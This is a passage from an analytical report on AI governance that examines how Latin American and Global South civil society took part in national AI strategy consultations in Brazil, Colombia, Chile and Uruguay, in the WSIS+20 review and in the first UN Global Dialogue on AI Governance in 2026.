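| No "AI for good" | The phrase remains, with a call for experts to test claimed benefits and a warning that AI is "no panacea" |
| No lists of risks | Partly accepted: a complete list is "a fool's errand", and the focus moves to who is vulnerable, but a long list of risks remains |
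| No trade-offs between rights | Governance should "help to identify and address trade-offs", without a limit to matters other than rights |
| A scientific body that starts from existing evidence | A panel that would study present capabilities as well as uncertain and emerging risks |
| No legal interoperability | Rejected: interoperable governance is a central aim |
| Freedom to use tax and competition law | Competition policy stays with national and regional authorities, and the UN could hold workshops on it; no recommendation on tax |
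| Oversight of development banks | No such function in any of the seven recommendations |

The advisory body was most receptive to ideas that required little commitment. It reported that every group it consulted, including companies, gave the strongest support to the principle of basing governance on human rights and other international commitments. But none of its seven recommendations would ban a use of AI or require a human rights impact assessment before a government buys a system.

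Its main proposal for addressing unequal power was a global fund for computing, data and training. It estimated that the fund would need $350 million to $1 billion a year, including in-kind contributions from companies. That was less than 1 per cent of private investment in AI in 2023. A fund of that size could help researchers in poorer countries train small and medium-sized models, but it would do little to change who controls the largest ones.

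Derechos Digitales has continued to raise the points that were left out. In *Intervention at UNESCO on AI Governance* (Derechos Digitales, 2026), it again called for oversight based on human rights and asked that global talks cover AI's effects on workers and the environment.

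## Latin American and Global South participation in AI decisions

In early 2022, Souza, Hernández and another colleague examined how the governments of Brazil, Colombia, Chile and Uruguay had consulted the public on their national AI strategies. They found that all four had invited comments, but that the people who commented had no part in analysing them or in making the decisions. More than a year later, Souza asked the UN to include civil society in every discussion of AI.

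### Four national strategies

The authors drew up a matrix of six criteria and sent it to people who had taken part in each consultation. They completed the answers from official documents. The criteria were:

- accessibility and openness, such as whether organisers had dealt with barriers of disability, distance or language;
- information and transparency, including who received an invitation and how long people had to reply;
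- diversity of gender, of marginalised groups and of places outside the big cities;
- effectiveness of the consultation, meaning clear aims and rules and satisfied participants;
- effective public engagement, which covers the number of participants and contributions and the participants' independence;
- accountability and traceability, or whether officials published the comments and explained why they accepted or rejected them.

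They also used a seven-step ladder of participation from a UN Food and Agriculture Organization document. The lowest step is contribution, where people add something to a programme that officials have already designed. The second is information sharing, where people learn about their rights and options, and the third is consultation, where they can comment without any assurance that officials will use their ideas. The fourth is cooperation and consensus building, where they negotiate and help set priorities. The top three are decision-making, partnership between equals, and empowerment, where officials hand over control of decisions and resources. For example, a ministry is consulting when it e-mails a draft and reads the replies, but it reaches the fourth step if it lets a disability group help choose what the policy will cover.

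All four countries went no further than consultation, although their processes differed a lot. The Colombian figures below are for the first draft of the country's ethical framework for AI. The authors had no breakdown by sector for the Chilean comments.

| | Brazil | Colombia | Chile | Uruguay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 110 | 31 | 209 | 6 |
| Comments | 972 | 309 | 209 | 20 |
| From companies | 20% | 49% | no data | 5% |
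| From civil society | 15% | 9% | no data | 85% |
| From individuals | 54% | 13% | no data | none |
| From academia | 11% | 6% | no data | 5% |
| From public institutions | 0.4% | 14% | no data | 5% |
| From the technical community | none listed | 9% | no data | none listed |

Uruguay treated its commenters best. The government replied to each one individually and gave reasons when it rejected a suggestion. But civil society's 85 per cent amounts to only 17 comments, and the local informants said that few people outside a small circle of specialists cared about the subject.

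Colombia's government opened five of its nine documents to comment. Companies sent almost half of the comments. The government held online discussions by invitation only, and it published the first draft as an image file, so readers could not search the text. Officials answered every comment, but often wrote only that a task force or expert council might consider the point.

Brazil received the most comments but gave no reasons for accepting or rejecting them. The individual participants included 57 men and 11 women. One informant recognised a proposal on regional cooperation in the final strategy. Another had argued that human rights should be the standard for judging AI systems, but found that the strategy was based mainly on ethics, the same preference that Souza criticised in UNESCO's Recommendation.

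Chile held the widest debate. By the government's count, more than 8,000 people joined regional, self-organised and online meetings before the consultation on the draft. One informant complained that this draft differed from the text experts had discussed, and that leading questions had helped push approval of some points as high as 75 per cent. Outsiders could not tell which changes had come from the meetings.

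Some of the figures are inconsistent. Hernández and colleagues give Colombia 13 participants in one chapter and 31 in another. They count six participants in Uruguay, but their percentages (73 for civil society and 9 for each of three other groups) fit 11. Much of the rest is opinion from very few people. Only two informants assessed the Brazilian process, and they disagreed about whether the government had used their comments, yet Hernández and colleagues treat Brazil as a positive case in their comparison. The people Hernández and colleagues thank for help with Uruguay include a former director at the agency that ran the consultation, which may have made the Uruguayan answers more favorable.

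The authors also don't explain how many criteria a country must meet to reach each step of the ladder, so it's unclear why Uruguay, which gave reasoned replies to comments, ranks the same as Brazil, which gave none. Still, their main finding doesn't depend on the counts, because commenting didn't lead to a share in the decision in any of the four countries.

Their six recommendations follow from these faults:

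1. Involve people from the design stage onwards.
2. Make sure that people of different genders, marginalised groups and people far from the cities are represented.
3. Offer offline ways to learn about a consultation and to reply.
4. Check the government's own procedures for unclear aims and rules.
5. Return to the policy later for dialogue and evaluation.
6. Let people trace what became of each comment.

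The last is easy with 20 comments, as in Uruguay. It would be harder with Brazil's 972, although officials could answer similar comments together.

### Souza's list of barriers

Souza returned to the subject at the ITU panel in Geneva on 8 July 2025, by then as an official of the UN human rights office. He began with the legal argument that people have a human right to take part in public affairs, so they should have a part in political decisions that concern them. He said some processes are not open at all and others are dangerous. According to Digital Watch's transcript, he said that people can put themselves and their community at risk merely by taking part in the debate on a single policy. He also mentioned people who cannot obtain documents or reach decision makers.

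Souza said organisers should publish the documents, the criteria for taking part and the names of participants. He wanted them to announce the agenda early enough for civil society to influence it, because "the agenda set is how we frame the question". He also asked for financial support for civil society, which struggles to pay for travel to Geneva and New York, and for online access that lets people argue their case during the discussion instead of finding out afterwards what happened. He called for independent mechanisms to deal with restrictions on participation.

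Paloma Lara Castro of Derechos Digitales named visas and language as further barriers. Lara Castro said that civil society might get three minutes to comment on several chapters of a text, and asked for joint sessions with states and a record of which suggestions negotiators had and had not used, and why. Hernández and colleagues had asked governments for much the same record in 2022. In its summary of the ITU session, Derechos Digitales also complained about "silence procedures", in which a text passes unless a state objects before a deadline, and civil society has no power to object.

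Souza recommended the São Paulo Multistakeholder Guidelines as a model. They come from NETmundial+10, a conference the Brazilian Internet Steering Committee organised in 2024. Bia Barbosa, who represents civil society on the committee, told the panel that the document contains 13 guidelines and 12 steps for running an open process. Organisers should identify all the groups a decision affects, respect their languages and share information with them. They should submit the final result to the wider community, then set up a way to carry out the decisions and hold participants to their commitments.

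A government that followed these steps would avoid most of the faults in the four national consultations, but the Guidelines are voluntary. When an audience member from Data Privacy Brasil asked how to get global decisions carried out locally, Barbosa had no full answer and suggested reminding the governments that had attended NETmundial+10 of what they had agreed there.

### Equal seats and unequal power

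Souza viewed the WSIS model more favourably than did Nandini Chami of IT for Change, an Indian organisation that works on technology and development. He called it a very important model for participation and said that, over 20 years, it had allowed civil society from the Global South to raise human rights problems with governments and technical experts.

Chami had argued just before that attending a meeting achieves little without power over its agenda. Multistakeholder meetings often treat all interests as equal, and people mistake the result for bottom-up participation. In public policy, someone has to weigh those interests and be accountable for the outcome. Chami added that such meetings turn political questions into technical ones. Participants discuss whether public digital systems are "open and interoperable" when they should ask whether they are democratic and accountable.

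Suppose a forum discusses a proposed data centre in a dry region, and the company, the ministry and a farmers' association each speak for three minutes. They get equal time, but the farmers may lose their water, while the company can build elsewhere. If the forum then agrees on a standard for measuring water use, that standard is useful, but the forum has not addressed whether anyone should build there.

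Souza and Chami disagree less than it seems, because Souza was comparing WSIS with processes that shut civil society out, while Chami was comparing it with democratic government. Souza also conceded that the right to participate is sometimes not respected and that whoever sets the agenda frames the debate. Chami's criticism applies most strongly to bodies in which companies help write the rules. In UN negotiations, states already make the decisions, and the difficulty is getting them to listen.

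### Whom civil society represents

Derechos Digitales and IT for Change are unelected, so a delegate from an elected government could fairly ask why a small non-profit should speak for Latin Americans. The Uruguayan consultation gives this objection some support, because civil society dominated it and Hernández and colleagues themselves noted that the government had sought out specialists rather than other people whose rights AI might affect.

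Organisations such as Derechos Digitales can answer the objection that nobody elected them by saying that they are asking for a hearing, not a vote, and that unelected companies attend the same meetings. Souza's appeal to a human right is a weaker answer, because that right belongs to people and doesn't entitle any particular organisation to a seat.

In April 2026 Derechos Digitales addressed the problem more directly in a statement to UNESCO on the UN's planned Global Dialogue on AI Governance. It asked the organisers to publish their criteria for choosing speakers and to favour people with ties to broader networks who could reflect collective views. It also asked for a civil society liaison to support the co-chairs. Latin American and Caribbean organisations and universities agreed on a joint position before the meeting, set out in Globethics' *A Fair, Sovereign and Inclusive AI Governance*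 (2026). A joint text makes it harder for one group to pass off its own view as the region's, although it doesn't show what the wider public thinks.

The best argument for including unelected NGOs in AI decisions is their knowledge. Venturini and Meira (2026), in *From the AI Accountability Gap to a Global Accountability Infrastructure*, argue that local communities are usually the first to identify harm from AI, well before it appears in global datasets or scientific reviews. An organisation doesn't need to be elected to document wrongly refused benefits, because others can check its evidence. The lack of a mandate is a good reason to deny NGOs a vote, but not to exclude them from discussions, though they would be more convincing if they always disclosed whom they had consulted.

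The rules of the first Global Dialogue made this question more important. According to Digital Watch's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance inaugural meeting*, non-governmental participants needed accreditation and nobody could attend purely as an individual. For example, a worker dismissed by an algorithm could not simply register and describe what had happened.

### A permanent Internet Governance Forum

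The WSIS+20 review ended on 17 December 2025, when governments adopted the UN General Assembly's *Outcome document of the high-level meeting of the General Assembly* (2025). They made the Internet Governance Forum permanent, according to CADE's *UN member states adopt WSIS+20 outcome document*. Lara Castro had asked for this at the July panel, and the European Union and others supported it.

The negotiations also showed two different ideas of Global South participation. Global Partners Digital (2025), a British non-profit, reports that members of the Group of 77, the main bloc of developing countries at the UN, worried that governments and companies in the Global North increasingly shape decisions that affect them. Late in the talks, negotiators discussed giving governments their own segment at the forum, which raised fears that the forum would become less multistakeholder. They settled on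 a governmental dialogue in which all stakeholders take part. A closed segment could have shifted influence from Latin American campaigners to Latin American ministries.

Permanence gives campaigners a regular place to meet officials, but it doesn't oblige those officials to act on what they hear.

### The first Global Dialogue

On 26 August 2025, the UN General Assembly set up two bodies that governments had promised in the Global Digital Compact. Resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), created the Global Dialogue and the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose 40 members assess evidence about the technology.

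On 18 March 2026, Lara Castro said in *Intervention at the Stakeholder Consultation for the Global Dialogue on AI Governance* that people from the Global South must be able to shape agendas and influence outcomes. Castro also asked for concrete results, and for venues outside New York because the migration situation in the United States could keep participants away.

Latin American governments were prominent at the first Dialogue, held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. The ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia co-chaired it, and Uruguay spoke for the Group of 77 and China. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports more than 3,000 attendees, with delegations from 163 countries and over 1,000 other organisations. The co-chairs elsewhere spoke of 2,200 participants from over 100 countries, and neither count shows who got to speak.

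Some civil society representatives had a formal role. Linda Bonyo, founder of the African organisation Lawyers Hub, co-chaired the human rights session with Spain's digital minister. In the United Nations' automatic transcript, *Respecting, protecting and promoting human rights*, she acknowledges civil society groups with few resources and participants from Africa and the rest of the Global South who had struggled to get visas.

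Jamila Venturini spoke for Derechos Digitales, which published her text on 29 July as *Intervention UN Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026). She answered two questions from the organisers. On manipulative design, she said teaching people about AI matters but "cannot become an excuse for impunity". She cited as an example a study of more than 100 apps on Google's Play Store, almost 70 per cent of which were advertised with sexualised or nude images of women. She wanted regulators to restrict systems whose providers cannot prove them safe for every type of user.

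In Derechos Digitales' *Intervention* (2026), Venturini responds to the second question, about AI's environmental footprint, by asking for civil society from the most affected regions to help design international mechanisms for transparency, accountability and redress. She proposes building on the Escazú Agreement, a Latin American and Caribbean treaty on access to information, participation and justice in environmental matters. The treaty is a stronger foundation than the São Paulo Guidelines because it binds the states that join it. But it covers environmental decisions, so it would help people who oppose a data centre more than people rejected by a welfare algorithm.

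Venturini also repeated the organisation's 2024 point about evidence from outside universities, and added that communities cannot wait for scientific consensus. She and her colleague Marina Meira later proposed a permanent international mechanism to collect such evidence alongside the Scientific Panel, with common standards for documenting it and independent funding for the groups documenting it. These standards would be essential because a panel of scientists has little reason to trust reports that use different methods.

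Five civil society coalitions reviewed the meeting in the Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026). Derechos Digitales, which belongs to several of the coalitions, dates the text 27 July. The coalitions welcomed the Dialogue and praised the co-chairs' efforts to include different groups. They also wrote that women and Indigenous peoples were underrepresented, that human rights received uneven attention, and that governments and other participants had few chances to talk directly.

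The coalitions' nine procedural requests mostly address problems Souza had listed a year earlier. They asked the UN to help people from the Global South obtain visas, continue its online and regional consultations, and give people who could not attend or speak a way to contribute. They also asked for organisers to confirm each speaker and announce panel changes at least two weeks ahead, and for adequate funding for the UN human rights office. The coalitions want a larger role in the process they are judging, but Bonyo's remarks from the chair support their complaint about visas.

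On the ladder that Hernández and colleagues used, the first Dialogue was a consultation with some elements of cooperation. People from outside government co-chaired sessions and helped steer the discussion. But the two ambassadors were responsible for the final summary, and nobody had to explain why a proposal was left out.

One request has already failed. According to the Global Network Initiative's *Reflections on the Inaugural UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, the next Dialogue will be in New York in 2027.
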